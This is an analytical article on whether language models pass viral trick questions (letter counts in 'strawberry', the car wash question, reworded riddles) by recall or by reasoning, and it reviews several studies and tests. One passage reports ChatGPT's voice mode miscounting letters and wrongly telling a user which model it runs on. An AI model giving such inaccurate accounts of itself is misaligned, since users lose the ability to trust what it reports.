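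Chance can't explain these results either. GPT-5 Chat was right about "strawberry" 100 times out of 100 and frequently wrong about a very similar word, which is good evidence that something in its training helped with "strawberry" in particular. Its wrong answer, "three", is also suspicious because it is the right answer for "strawberry". GPT-5 Chat may have learned to say "three" when someone asks about the letters in a berry's name, which would be a false solution template.

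Passing both tests does not prove that a model can count letters. In 2024 the typical wrong answer was "two", which is the correct number of b's in "blueberry", so a model that had memorised "three" for "strawberry" and still guessed "two" for everything else would have passed both. But in answers that Woolf printed, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4.1 both wrote out all nine letters of "blueberry", and Sonnet 4 marked each one as a b or not a b. These models were evidently using a procedure that would work for other words, and they had finished training before "blueberry" became famous.

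Models continued to fail when the question was changed in other ways. Rabe and colleagues published screenshots from November 2025 in which ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini made mistakes on variations of the question, such as ones with misspelled or made-up words. Because the researchers were looking for failures, the screenshots show that the models could fail but not how often, though the researchers report that failures were not hard to find. They also present screenshots from January 2026 as evidence that developers explicitly trained recent models on the "strawberry" question, but the answers in those screenshots could equally come from the many web pages about it.

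### The announcement of April 2026

On 28 April 2026, ChatGPT's official X account announced that ChatGPT could "at long last" count the r's in "strawberry". According to TechRadar's *ChatGPT just announced it can finally pass the simple "how many 'r's in strawberry" test* (2026), one user promptly replied with a screenshot of ChatGPT counting only one r in "cranberry". TechRadar's AI editor then tried both words on GPT-5.5. It was right about "strawberry" but counted two r's in "cranberry", and when he questioned that answer, it responded that it had miscounted.

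TechRadar suggested that OpenAI might have hard-coded the answer for specific cases. The failures fit that suggestion in one respect, because "cranberry" also has three r's and a model with a loose rule that the names of berries have three would have passed. If GPT-5.5 did rely on a memorised answer, that answer must have been tied closely to the word "strawberry", whereas GPT-5 Chat seemed to carry "three" over to "blueberry".

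But this was a handful of uncontrolled trials. Suppose GPT-5.5 had memorised no answers and counted letters correctly 80% of the time in any word. Someone who tried each word once would still see it get "strawberry" right and "cranberry" wrong 16% of the time. Twenty tries at each word, in new conversations with the same settings, would have been far more informative.

It is also unclear from the brief announcement what had changed. OpenAI's GPT-5 Chat had already answered the question correctly 100 times in a row eight months before the April 2026 post. The post may have been a joke about an old embarrassment, or OpenAI may have changed something in the product.

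The account also claimed that ChatGPT could now handle the car wash question. When TechRadar's editor tried it, GPT-5.5 still recommended walking, as did Claude Sonnet 4.6. Gemini and Grok both answered that the car would have to come along, and Grok added that the question had become a popular test of whether a person or an AI understands the actual goal. Grok's training data or web search results had evidently included discussion of the question, so its correct answer is weak evidence of reasoning. GPT-5.5's failure is a little more informative, because it shows that if OpenAI had tried to patch both questions before announcing that they were fixed, the patch did not work reliably even on the original question.

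### With and without a reasoning mode

In October 2026, Larni and colleagues reported that a reasoning mode helps more recent models. For words of six or more tokens, accuracy at giving the length was 46.2% without it and 75% with it. These figures exaggerate the benefit because the two groups of models only partly overlapped, and the smallest models ran only without a reasoning mode.

It is fairer to compare the same model with and without reasoning. With four worked examples in the prompt, Qwen3.6-27B gave the correct length for 96.5% of English words without reasoning and for all of them with it. Gemma 4 got 94.5% either way. On a related task, recognising palindromes, reasoning lowered Qwen3.6-27B's accuracy from 95.2% to 88.6%.

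The differences may be this small partly because a model can reason without a reasoning mode. *Thinking Inertia* (2026) reports that models keep writing out their thinking when users have switched it off. The Claude models in Woolf's test likewise spelled out "blueberry" in their answers. A tester therefore has to read the answers to find out whether a model wrote out the letters before counting them, because the setting is an unreliable guide.

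The eight models are also fairly small, with at most 32 billion parameters, and may count less well than the best commercial models. A broader test suggests that even the best models are not perfectly reliable on easy questions. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) describes a new Google DeepMind exam that measures how often models get easy questions right every time. The best model scored 92.4%. The exam isn't specifically about letters, but it suggests that people who look for failures on simple questions will keep finding some.

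### Recall, skill or a weaker model

*Why AI can solve hard math problems but can't count* (Yank-Jacobs, 2026) listed new failures in June 2026. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, suggested that there are p's in "Google", and ChatGPT had trouble counting the n's in the days of the week. AI systems were by then solving research problems in mathematics, which raises the question of whether these answers came from each company's best model.

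In at least one case it had not. *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted* (Landymore, 2026) describes a video from that September in which a user asks ChatGPT's voice mode how many e's are in "seventeen". It says three, then spells the word correctly, with all four e's, and still says three. It also tells the user that it runs on GPT-6. An OpenAI employee replied that the voice mode was using an older model called GPT-Live-1, which can pass difficult questions to a stronger model but had not done so here.

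A product can therefore fail on a question that the company's best model would get right. The failure could also appear to be fixed overnight, without new training, if the company changed which model answers the question. But the use of a weaker model is only part of the explanation, because it doesn't show why that model fails. GPT-Live-1 spelled the word correctly but still miscounted its letters, so hidden spelling can't have been the whole problem. It had also answered before spelling the word, and it didn't change its answer afterwards.

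The routing explanation is plausible for "cranberry" too. Letter counting looks easy, so a system that saves money by reserving its reasoning model for hard questions might well answer without reasoning. TechRadar does not report whether GPT-5.5 reasoned before answering, so we can't tell whether the model is weak or answered too quickly.

For GPT-5 Chat, memorisation is the better explanation, because Woolf tested it on both words and it was reliable only on the famous one. For the Claude models in his test, and for GPT-4o when Xu and Ma told it to reason, a narrow skill is a much better explanation, because they either wrote out their steps or succeeded on hundreds of words that had never been famous. The same model can have both a memorised answer and the skill. GPT-5 Chat sometimes began with "three", listed the letters of "blueberry" and corrected itself, so it evidently could count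 the b's but didn't always do so before answering.

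## The car wash question and the models that passed before it was famous

It is hard to find a model that trained before "strawberry" became famous, because people had been asking models about letters for so long. The car wash question has a clear starting date of 15 February 2026, when a Mastodon user called Kévin posted it with the replies of Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral, all of which recommended walking. According to Jo, the post then reached the technology forum Hacker News, where it drew 943 comments. Some models already answered correctly even though they had finished training before 15 February and so cannot have learned the answer from these reactions.

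### Fifty-three models and ten thousand people

Little more than a week after the post, Wunderlich published Opper's test of 53 models. Each model had to choose "walk" or "drive" and fill in a field with its reasoning. Opper used no system prompt and kept each provider's default settings. On the first run, 11 models chose "drive", the correct answer. Over ten more runs, five models chose it every time: Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite and Grok-4. Another 15 chose it some of the time, and 33 never did.

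A model's score over ten runs can depend partly on luck. A model with an 80% success rate has an 11% chance of getting all ten right, and one with a 10% success rate has a 35% chance of getting none right. Opper also has a commercial interest in the result. It sells tools for adding context to prompts, and Wunderlich recommends adding context to fix this kind of failure. But the company published the models' answers, so anyone can check the counts.

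The format may have made the question harder. A forced choice doesn't let a model ask where the car is. Opper's published records list the answer before the reasoning. If the models wrote them in that order, those without a reasoning mode had to choose before writing anything about the car. The default settings matter too, because some models reason only when the user asks them to. In IBM's *The viral "car wash" LLM challenge doesn't mean what you think*, IBM scientist Chris Hay says the models that fail the question are typically small or have "thinking" switched off. Some of the 33 models that never passed might therefore have passed with other settings.

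Many people objected that humans would fail as well, so Opper had a survey company, Rapidata, put the same forced choice to 10,000 people. Of these, 71.5% chose "drive", a higher rate than all but seven of the models. Wunderlich notes that GPT-5, with seven correct answers out of ten, was about as reliable as the average human. The comparison is loose, because GPT-5's answers varied when the question was repeated, whereas the survey asked each person only once and can't show whether their answers would vary too.

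The question still counts as a trick question that most people can answer, though the majority is smaller than the jokes about it implied. Some people who got it wrong probably tapped a button without thinking. Others may have assumed that nobody would ask unless walking made sense, perhaps because the car was already at the car wash. This second explanation doesn't account for the models' errors. Claude Opus 4.5 recommended walking partly because the user would otherwise have to start the car, back out and find a parking space, so its answer was evidently based on the car being at home.

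### What the release dates rule out

Google released Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite in February 2025, Gemini 3 Pro that November and Gemini 3 Flash in December. Grok-4 came out in July 2025. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the most recent of these models, on 5 February 2026, ten days before the Mastodon post. A model's training data must end before its release, and often ends much earlier. Google gives January 2025 as the knowledge cutoff for both Gemini 3 models, and Anthropic gives August 2025 as the cutoff for Opus 4.6's training data.

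These five models therefore can't have learned to recommend driving from the publicity, unless their developers changed them after release. The same is true of GPT-5's seven correct answers, as OpenAI had released the model in August 2025. This is firmer evidence than most of the evidence on letter counting, because it doesn't depend on guessing what the training data contained.

Developers sometimes update a model without changing its name, but this could explain Opper's results only if three companies had noticed the post, retrained five models and released them in just over a week. Google had little reason to do this for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, which was a year old and had several successors. A quick change to a chat app's system prompt would not have affected Opper's test, which used the API.

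A more serious limit is that the dates rule out only this question's publicity as the reason the models passed. The training data may have contained older puzzles in which the owner of something has to bring it along, or the developers may have trained the models on questions with unstated requirements. Either could have taught a model a solution template or a narrow skill. Ordinary text may also have helped, since people who write about going to a car wash nearly always drive there.

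### Right answers for doubtful reasons

Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite stands out among the five because it is a small, cheap model, and the larger, newer Gemini 2.5 Pro got only four out of ten. In one of Opper's recorded answers, Flash Lite wrote that walking was "feasible" but driving "more convenient for a car wash". Walking isn't feasible if the car has to be there, so the model may simply have tended to choose driving.

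Li and colleagues also found such a tendency in seven open-weight models. They compared the probabilities of "walk" and "drive" as the final word of the answer while varying the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. The car has to be at the car wash however far away it is, so a model that applied this requirement would favour driving equally at every distance. None of the seven did. Their preference for walking faded with distance along much the same curve as it did for a trip to a coffee shop, with the whole curve shifted towards driving. For six models the shift was too small to change the answer at short distances, and they switched to driving only somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres.

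The seventh, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, favoured driving in all six phrasings of the question at 100 metres. But it had only a weak preference for walking to begin with, favouring it by odds of about 2.5 to 1 even for coffee 10 metres away. The car wash shifted the odds towards driving by a factor of about 12, making driving the favourite by about 5 to 1. Most of the other models also shifted towards driving, but from a much stronger preference for walking.

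A similar tendency would explain Flash Lite's perfect score, although Li and colleagues did not test that model. It is also unclear how stable such tendencies are. GPT-OSS-120B answered correctly in only one of ten runs when Opper tested it with a shorter distance and a different answer format.

Perplexity's Sonar gave a right answer for a reason that had nothing to do with the car. On Opper's first run, it concluded that the user should drive because walking burns calories, producing food to replace them takes energy, and walking 50 metres therefore pollutes more than driving. In all ten reruns it gave the same argument about food energy but concluded that the user should walk. Sonar Pro also passed the first run with this argument, and used it again whenever it chose "drive" in the reruns. Excluding these two leaves nine of the 11 models that passed the first run as possible cases of relevant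 reasoning.

The opposite also happened. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that driving might make sense if the user had to take the car through the wash anyway, but then chose "walk" without using this deciding fact.

### Knowing that the car must be there

Jo's first prompt experiment helps explain how a model can miss a fact it knows. The second part of the four-part instruction had Sonnet 4.5 describe the task. In all 17 correct answers, the model described it as getting the car to the car wash, while in the three wrong ones it described the task in terms of getting the person there. Without adding any facts about cars, the instruction made the model write down the purpose of the trip before choosing how to travel, and that description then influenced the rest of the answer.

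Supplying facts worked less well. When Jo told the model what car the user had and that it was parked in the driveway, but left out the four steps, the model was right in only 30% of trials. Telling the model that it was an expert adviser did not affect its accuracy.

After each wrong answer, Jo also asked, "How will I get my car washed if I am walking?" With no system prompt, the model then corrected itself in 95% of trials. This shows that it could work out the consequences of leaving the car at home once something drew its attention to them. The question is a broad hint, as Jo acknowledges, so the result doesn't show that the model would have found the mistake alone.

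In the follow-up on Sonnet 4.6, the instruction always worked alone but usually failed inside a prompt of more than 60 lines from an interview-coaching product. Jo tried that prompt with two user profiles, and one produced no correct answers.

*Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* attributes the failures to other instructions in the long prompt, such as "Lead with specifics", which encouraged the model to answer before reasoning. In a separate manual test, the model began with "Short answer: Walk.", then worked through the four steps, stated that the car had to be there, and ended by telling the user to drive. An early "walk" can bias the rest of the answer toward walking or, as in this test, make the reply contradict itself.

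Jo's counts only partly support this explanation. None of the 20 answers from the profile that scored zero mentioned that the car had to be at the car wash. If the model had merely answered too early and reasoned afterwards, some of them should have. With the other profile, only two of the six correct answers mentioned the requirement. Jo detected these mentions by searching for set phrases and could have missed some. The long prompt also asked for answers of 30 to 60 words, which may have left little room for the four steps, and it told Claude to play a job candidate. Changing one instruction at a time would show which ones lowered the score.

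Even so, all these trials used the same model, Sonnet 4.6, so the range from 0% to 100% can't reflect differences in what it had learned. The model could answer correctly but often didn't. Wu and colleagues found something similar with their new questions. When a model had noticed that a plan was impossible but helped with it anyway, it could often state the relevant fact once the researchers removed the misleading task.

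This complicates the choice between better reasoning and a memorised answer. A later model may pass because it has learned to state the goal of a request before answering, which is what Jo's instruction made Sonnet 4.5 do. It would know nothing new about car washes, but it would use what it knows more reliably and could improve on other questions too. With the instruction, Sonnet 4.6 passed 100% of the time, against 85% for Sonnet 4.5. Publicity is unlikely to explain the difference, because Anthropic released Sonnet 4.6 only two days after the Mastodon post. But Jo didn't try Sonnet 4.6 without a system prompt, so the experiment can't show whether it had also improved without the instruction. TechRadar's single attempt in April, which got "walk", suggests it was still unreliable.

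### Retests after the publicity

Marina Danilevsky, a research scientist at IBM, said that people could no longer reproduce the failure because the question was on Reddit: "It's been learned." Later tests contradict this. In *The Carwash Test, Part II* (2026), Christopher Horrocks reports that 21 of 51 runs on 3 May failed. Nearly all the runs used a reworded question about a dirty car and a car wash 100 feet away. He used ordinary chat products and normally asked each model once per setting.

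OpenAI's GPT-5.2, 5.3, 5.4 and 5.5 all recommended walking with reasoning switched off, but all except GPT-5.4 correctly recommended driving with it on. This dependence on reasoning would be surprising if the models had learned the answer from the publicity, because a model can give a stored answer without working anything out. The pattern looks more like the letter-counting results for GPT-4o, which could count letters but often didn't unless told to reason.

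However, the four wrong answers were identical word for word, and Horrocks concludes that they came from one source behind four product names. If he is right, the run labelled GPT-5.5 with reasoning off may not have tested GPT-5.5, and GPT-5.5 itself could still have had a stored answer.

It is also hard to tell which of these models could have been trained on text about the question. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, lists GPT-5.4's release date as 5 March 2026, less than three weeks after the post. According to the newsletter Every, GPT-5.4 shared its pretraining with earlier GPT-5 models, so its pretraining data can't include reactions to the post, though OpenAI could have added something about the question in post-training. GPT-5.5 had a new pretraining run, which makes it more plausible that its training data included the question. This is still uncertain, because a model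 released in April can have training data that ends well before February.

Single tries are a poor basis for comparing versions. GPT-5.4 failed in both of Horrocks's settings but chose driving in Opper's *AI Roundtable Poll · 5 models*, where GPT-5.2 chose walking. Grok 4.3 failed in the mode that sets its own reasoning time, but passed in both its fast mode and its most deliberate one. Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Plus failed in all three of its modes, including the one with reasoning, while a smaller Qwen model passed with and without reasoning. Hay's explanation that failures come from small models or from switching off reasoning is therefore useful as a general tendency, but it has clear exceptions.

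New versions didn't always do better. Mistral 3 had answered correctly in two of three modes in March. Its replacement, Mistral Medium 3.5, recommended walking in two modes in May and asked clarifying questions instead of answering in the third. DeepSeek R1 failed in April but passed in May. Horrocks attributes the change to an update by DeepSeek but doesn't say whether the company was responding to the question. R1 had only one try on each date, so the change could also be chance.

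Claude Opus 4.7 passed, but Horrocks points out that people had tested this question on Anthropic's models more than on any other company's, so exposure might have influenced their training. However, Opus 4.6 had already answered correctly ten times out of ten in Opper's test without any exposure to the publicity, so Opus 4.7's success needs no special explanation. The Gemini 3 models were also reliable in Opper's test, and *The Carwash Test* reports that they passed in all three versions Horrocks tried in March. For these models, a later success on the original question is not evidence of a fix, because they had not been failing it before.

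### When a model recognises the question

A model may identify a question as a puzzle without solving it. In April, DeepSeek R1 reached the right answer in its written reasoning, then classed the question as a riddle and switched to "walk". In May it still called the question a "humorous or paradoxical riddle" but kept the right answer. Wu and colleagues printed a reply, from either Gemini or DeepSeek, that called the question "trickier than it sounds" and then recommended walking.

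Recognising the question can also help a model that hasn't memorised the answer. People who suspect a trick look for one, and a model that has learned how people write about trick questions may do the same. It would then answer the famous question correctly but still be likely to miss the same requirement in an ordinary request, such as a long message about a day's errands. This differs from memorising "drive", but a test that uses only the famous wording would give the same result in both cases.

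Models can also recognise the question through web search, but this doesn't always help. In an Opper poll about a car wash 50 yards away, Sonar Pro found a discussion of the 100-metre version. Its answer cited the discussion as support for walking and added that 50 yards was even shorter. Much of the writing about the question quotes wrong answers, so a model that uses web search can copy them.

Testers can try to prevent this. Microsoft Copilot runs other companies' models, and when Horrocks tested it, he added an instruction not to search the web or the user's files (*The Carwash Test*, methodology page). GPT-5.2 then passed with reasoning off, although it had failed in ChatGPT. He suggests that the instruction avoided whatever produced the identical answers in ChatGPT. But it also told the model to answer "using only your own reasoning", which may have encouraged it to think about the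 problem first. Turning search off in the settings and leaving the question unchanged would be a cleaner test. Even then, a model might recognise the question from its training without mentioning it.

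## Riddles reworded so that the familiar answer is wrong

Researchers can keep the form of a well-known riddle but change a detail so that the usual answer is wrong. A model that recalls that answer will fail. The altered riddle is normally easier than the original, so a model that works out its answers should do at least as well on it.

### The cowboy who leaves on Monday

In a well-known riddle, a cowboy arrives in town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday. The usual explanation is that Friday is his horse's name. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) replaces the last "Friday" with "Monday", which leaves nothing to explain, because Monday is three days after Friday. A model that still gives a trick answer is responding to the form of the question rather than its content.

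They collected 30 riddles from the internet and altered each one in this way. In the version of the cowboy riddle they tested, he arrives on Sunday and stays one night. In another riddle, three girls share one umbrella on the way to school and stay dry because it isn't raining. In the altered version, it is raining, but the girls have three umbrellas.

Fascendini and colleagues put all 60 questions to nine models, ten times each, and asked for one definitive answer with a one-sentence explanation. They also gave 100 people at Princeton University three real riddles and three altered ones each. On average, the models answered 84.9% of the real riddles correctly but only 50.7% of the altered ones. The people did better on the altered riddles, answering 80.5% correctly, compared with 50.5% of the real ones. In 90.8% of their errors on altered riddles, the models treated the riddle as having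 a trick when it had none.

Results differ widely between models, which the averages don't show. The last column comes from a separate test of how well each model had memorised the original riddles.

| | Real riddles correct | Altered riddles correct | Real riddles completed almost word for word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% | 43% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% | 43% |
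| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.3% | 47.0% | 30% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.3% | 46.1% | 27% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 43.3% | 30% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.0% | 39.3% | 30% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 57.4% | 10% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 73.5% | 50.7% | 3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73.4% | 50.4% | 10% |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% | not tested |

Claude Opus 4.6, which chose "drive" ten times out of ten in Opper's car wash test, did best on the real riddles and worst on the altered ones. These results are compatible because the car wash question didn't yet have a famous answer to recall. They show that a model can reliably avoid one new trap and still fall for altered versions of old riddles.

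Some of the altered riddles have more than one defensible answer. Fascendini and colleagues tried to allow for this by accepting any alternative they judged logically valid. For the cowboy riddle, they accepted the answer that his horse is called Sunday and he left on a Monday, so a recalled trick could count as correct. In the original version of another riddle, two fathers and two sons catch three fish and have one each, because they are a grandfather, a father and a son. The altered version has four fish, and the answer key accepts only four people, although three people could also have one each with a fish left over. A few items like this can't explain why Opus 4.6's score dropped by 63 percentage points, especially as Gemini 3.1 Pro's dropped by only ten on the same items.

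### How fair is the comparison with people?

The Princeton participants missed about a fifth of the altered riddles even with no time limit, so Gemini 3.1 Pro did slightly better than they did. Assuming that people would score 100% on such questions overstates how far models fall short of them.

The participants also had an advantage, because most of them seem not to have known the riddles, whereas the models knew many of them. Fascendini and colleagues excluded answers from people who were already familiar with a riddle, which removed only eight of 600. Someone who has heard the cowboy riddle many times might also blurt out that Friday is a horse. *Misguided Attention* (cpldcpu, 2024), a public collection of altered puzzles on GitHub, compares the models' mistakes to the Einstellung effect, in which people apply a practised routine to a problem that it doesn't fit. A fairer experiment would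 teach people the original riddles and test them on the altered ones some days later.

Another part of the explanation may be that people tend to take questions literally, which works for altered riddles but not for real ones. People also adapted to the question more than the models did. They looked for a trick in 63.3% of real riddles and 11.6% of altered ones, compared with 82.7% and 49.7% for the models.

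### Knowing the riddle by heart

Fascendini and colleagues measured how well each model remembered the riddles by giving it the first 40% of a riddle's words and asking it to continue word for word. They chose 40% because a shorter opening often doesn't identify the riddle, while a longer one leaves little except a stock ending such as "How is that possible?", which a model could guess. All nine models could complete the riddle about an echo, which speaks without a mouth and hears without ears. No model could complete certain other riddles.

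The models that completed more riddles also tended to answer more of them correctly. This is weak evidence of recall, because a more capable model could be better at both. A second analysis is more convincing because it allowed for general differences between models and between riddles. When a model's recall of a particular riddle was one standard deviation higher, its odds of answering that riddle correctly were 43% higher, and its odds of answering the altered version correctly were 24% lower. For a model with an even chance of getting an altered riddle right, that would reduce the chance from 50% to about 43%.

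Better reasoning seems unlikely to produce this pattern. A model that could reason through the cowboy riddle should do well on both versions, whereas a stored answer would help with the original and hurt with the reworded one.

But the effect is too small to explain most of the failures. Llama 3.3 70B completed only 10% of the riddles and still got half of the altered ones wrong. It may have memorised some answers without the riddles' exact wording, which this test would miss. It may also have learned to give trick answers to questions that sound like riddles, which would cause errors even on riddles that weren't in its training data.

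A model that has memorised the answer to a viral question won't necessarily fail when the question changes. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed as many riddles as Opus 4.6 but got 86.0% of the altered ones right, so it had evidently memorised many of the famous answers and usually didn't give them when they no longer fitted.

### Puzzles with the difficulty removed

In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025), Malek, Ge and colleagues similarly made small edits to 97 logic and maths puzzles, turning each into an "unpuzzle" with an obvious answer.

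One of the originals is about an island with 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. The question is whether they can all end up the same colour. They can't, because two of the colours would have to reach zero together. Each meeting either leaves the difference between any two colours' numbers unchanged or changes it by three, so those two would have to start equal or a multiple of three apart, and no two of 13, 15 and 17 are. The unpuzzle has 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, so the purple and yellow ones can pair off and all turn maroon.

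All ten models in the main comparison did worse on the easy versions. GPT-4o fell from 75.3% on the puzzles to 19.6% on the unpuzzles, o1 from 86.7% to 59.8%, and o3, a later OpenAI reasoning model, from 87.6% to 74.2%. Many answers contained pieces of the original solution. Malek and colleagues found them in 38 of o1's 97 answers, and 22 of those 38 were wrong and repeated the original solution almost exactly. When they asked o1 how many ducks there are if five of them surround a chicken, it answered three, which is the answer to a well-known riddle about ducks in a row, and its explanation described the chicken as "actually just one of the three".

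Marking only the final answer can miss this. On the chameleon unpuzzle, o1 correctly answered "yes", but it did so by working through the argument about multiples of three and finding that the argument no longer ruled out maroon. It never mentioned that the purple and yellow chameleons could simply pair off.

To test whether models do badly on unpuzzles because they are bad at easy logic, Malek and colleagues rewrote 64 of them with the same logic in a new setting. The chameleons, for example, became football fans who switch teams whenever they meet a rival. All nine models in this comparison did better on the rewritten versions. GPT-4o rose from 33% to 52%, o1 from 50% to 59% and o3 from 75% to 80%. The models could therefore do some of the reasoning they had failed to do when the wording was familiar.

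However, the way they chose the questions exaggerates both results. They told the people writing unpuzzles to check that large models still gave the old answer, and to try again if the models didn't. For the rewritten versions, they asked a model to write each one and discarded it if the same model couldn't solve it. Some of the difference between the two sets would therefore appear even if memory had no effect. Marcus and Davis's prompts for GPT-3 have a similar problem, since they were also chosen because a model failed them. o1's chicken answer is still an example of recitation, however long it took to find, but the selection makes the percentages a poor guide to how often models recite. Fascendini and colleagues describe no such filter, so their figures are more useful for that.

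Several of the researchers behind the unpuzzles worked at Google DeepMind, and in July 2025 they wrote that they hoped the unpuzzles could be used to improve models. In the riddle study the following year, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro got 47.0% of the altered riddles right and its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 86.0%. Google may have trained the newer model on altered puzzles, but nothing in either paper shows that it did, and general improvement could also explain the rise. If Google did train for this, the model learned more than a list of answers, because most of the altered riddles in the later study are not versions of the logic puzzles in the earlier one.

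### Bald dogs, clockwise ants and infertile rabbits

A wrong answer is evidence of recall only if the question has a clear right answer. In *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) tested models on 25 classic puzzles and 149 variants. They report that leading models were nearly perfect on the originals, but the best, o3, got only 59.7% of the variants right.

In one of the odder variants, a man and his dog are on opposite sides of a river on a hot, rainy day. The dog crosses without using the bridge and without getting any fur wet. The expected answer is that the dog is bald. The heat is presumably there to rule out the usual answer, that the river is frozen, but the dog could still have crossed by boat. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues recognised that some questions were too open and rewrote 43 of them to limit the possible answers. This one now asks whether it is more likely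 that the river is frozen or that the dog is bald.

A model may also treat the change as a typing error. In a classic puzzle, three ants sit at the corners of a triangle, and each picks a direction at random and walks along the edge. The chance that two collide is three in four. In the variant, all the ants "randomly pick the clockwise direction", so the chance is zero. The GPT, Gemini and Claude models all answered three in four. One wrote that it took the phrase to mean "randomly pick a direction". This is a sensible guess, because nobody can pick at random from one option, and many people would also assume a mistake. The most helpful reply would answer the question as written and mention the suspected error.

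In other cases, the change is harder to mistake for a typo. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, altered a famous problem about how fast a pair of rabbits multiplies by making the rabbits permanently infertile, so that there will always be two. A reasoning model dismissed this reading as trivial, treated the rabbits as only temporarily infertile, and calculated the usual growth. In another case, a model was told outright that the problem was not the Tower of Hanoi, a classic puzzle about moving disks between pegs, and treated this statement as a typo.

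Jang and colleagues tested the typing-error explanation on altered competition maths problems rather than riddles. They told the model Qwen3-32B that the problem contained no typing errors and that it must follow the instructions. Its accuracy rose from 29.6% to between 36% and 43%, depending on the wording of the hint, but it had scored 72.8% on the original problems. Suspected errors therefore seem to explain some of the failures but not most of them. The large drops in *Recitation over Reasoning*, which persisted despite a similar instruction, support the same conclusion.

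### Does a reasoning mode help?

The main limit of the riddle study is that none of the models used a reasoning mode, according to Fascendini and colleagues. The prompt also asked for only an answer and a one-sentence explanation, which left little room for written reasoning. Reasoning before answering made GPT-4o much better at counting letters. It might also help with altered riddles, but studies from 2025 give conflicting evidence.

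In the tests by Mukhopadhyay and colleagues, o3, which reasons before answering, got 59.7% of the variants right, compared with 29.5% for GPT-4o, which doesn't. o3 solved 48 variants that GPT-4o got wrong, and missed only three that GPT-4o solved. This suggests that written reasoning lets a model check a remembered answer against the question, but o3's newer training could also have helped in other ways. The gap was smaller for other companies' models. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 58.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 48.3%, while Claude Sonnet 4 scored 54.4% and the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet 46.3%. The older Claude model solved 25 variants that the newer one got wrong.

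Switching reasoning on and off in the same model is more informative. Jang and colleagues did this with 80 altered puzzles, asking each one 16 times. Reasoning made most models worse. Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell from 73.3% to 52.8% and Qwen3-32B from 67.7% to 37.2%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash stayed at about 66%. The 80 puzzles were based on only ten originals, so trouble with one or two famous puzzles could change a score substantially. Even so, the drops are large, and they go in the opposite direction from the difference between GPT-4o and o3.

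The models' answers usually reflected the change at first. Jang and colleagues had another model check whether the opening paragraphs of each answer reflected the altered conditions. For Qwen3-32B with reasoning, they did 96% of the time, yet only 37% of its final answers were correct, because it often abandoned those conditions later in its reasoning. Cutting its reasoning short raised accuracy on the altered maths problems from 29.6% to 51.5%, but lowered it on the original problems from 72.8% to 28.7%, so it isn't a practical remedy.

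Results from Malek and colleagues are also mixed. The best model on the unpuzzles was o3, a reasoning model. But on the set of 64, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 53% and its reasoning version, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, only 36%. The reasoning version also did worse on the rewritten questions, at 48% against 70%, so recall doesn't fully explain its trouble with easy questions. *Detecting Generalization Deficits in Large Language and Reasoning Models* (Nezhurina et al., 2026) likewise reports that reasoning models do clearly better on simple problems but that their scores still fluctuate when the wording changes.

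Reasoning may help when a model uses it to check its first idea, and hurt when the model uses it to justify treating the question as the familiar riddle. The way developers trained the model to reason probably determines which happens. The two studies that compared reasoning models most directly used models from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence of how often current models do either. The obvious next experiment is to run the 30 riddle pairs on 2026 models with reasoning on and off.

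That experiment might also explain why Gemini 3.1 Pro did so well. Fascendini and colleagues describe switching reasoning off only for Qwen3.5, because its long answers kept timing out, and they left the other models on their default settings. If Gemini 3.1 Pro reasoned by default without showing it, this could account for some of its lead. But Gemini 2.5 Pro also ran on default settings and got fewer than half of the altered riddles right, so hidden reasoning alone would not be enough.

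Instructions can also help a little. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues wrote a prompt that told models to read the puzzle twice, avoid memorised solutions and standard interpretations, and check the answer against the original question. With this prompt, five small open-weight models improved by 4.7 to 10.1 percentage points. If Anthropic's instruction to quote a puzzle's constraints had a similar effect on Claude, Claude would have solved some more of the altered puzzles but still failed many others.

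### When the altered riddles become famous

An altered riddle works as a test because models have been trained on the original and not the alteration, which stops being true once people publish the altered versions. cpldcpu put the *Misguided Attention* collection on GitHub in May 2024 and has added to it since, with many contributions from other users. In one item, the reader must decide whether to divert a runaway trolley from five people who are already dead towards one living person. In another, someone puts a dead cat into Schrödinger's box, and the question is how likely it is to be alive. In a third, the reader has to measure six litres with a six-litre jug and a twelve-litre jug.

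Some questions in the collection are unclear. One includes the usual rules about a farmer, a wolf, a goat and a cabbage, but the only stated task is to get the goat across the river. cpldcpu complains that models give the long solution to the original puzzle. But that solution does get the goat across, and someone who mentions the wolf and the cabbage may well want them across too.

In January 2025, cpldcpu reported that models had steadily improved on these questions, especially since OpenAI's o1 introduced a form of reasoning that could correct earlier mistakes. OpenAI released o1 only four months after the collection appeared, so reasoning is a more likely cause of its improvement than leaked answers. The cause is much harder to determine for later models. The page contains the questions and comments on what models get wrong, such as a note that the answer to one riddle is "definitely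 not a candle". A model trained on that page could learn not to answer "candle" without learning to read riddles more carefully.

Publicity of this kind makes a model's success less informative but has little effect on what its failure shows. Some of the altered riddles in the 2026 study resemble older ones. In one well-known riddle, the lions haven't eaten for three years and are therefore dead, and Mukhopadhyay and colleagues had already published a version in which they have gone only three days without food. If any of the nine models had seen that version, it should have raised their scores, but most of them still did badly.

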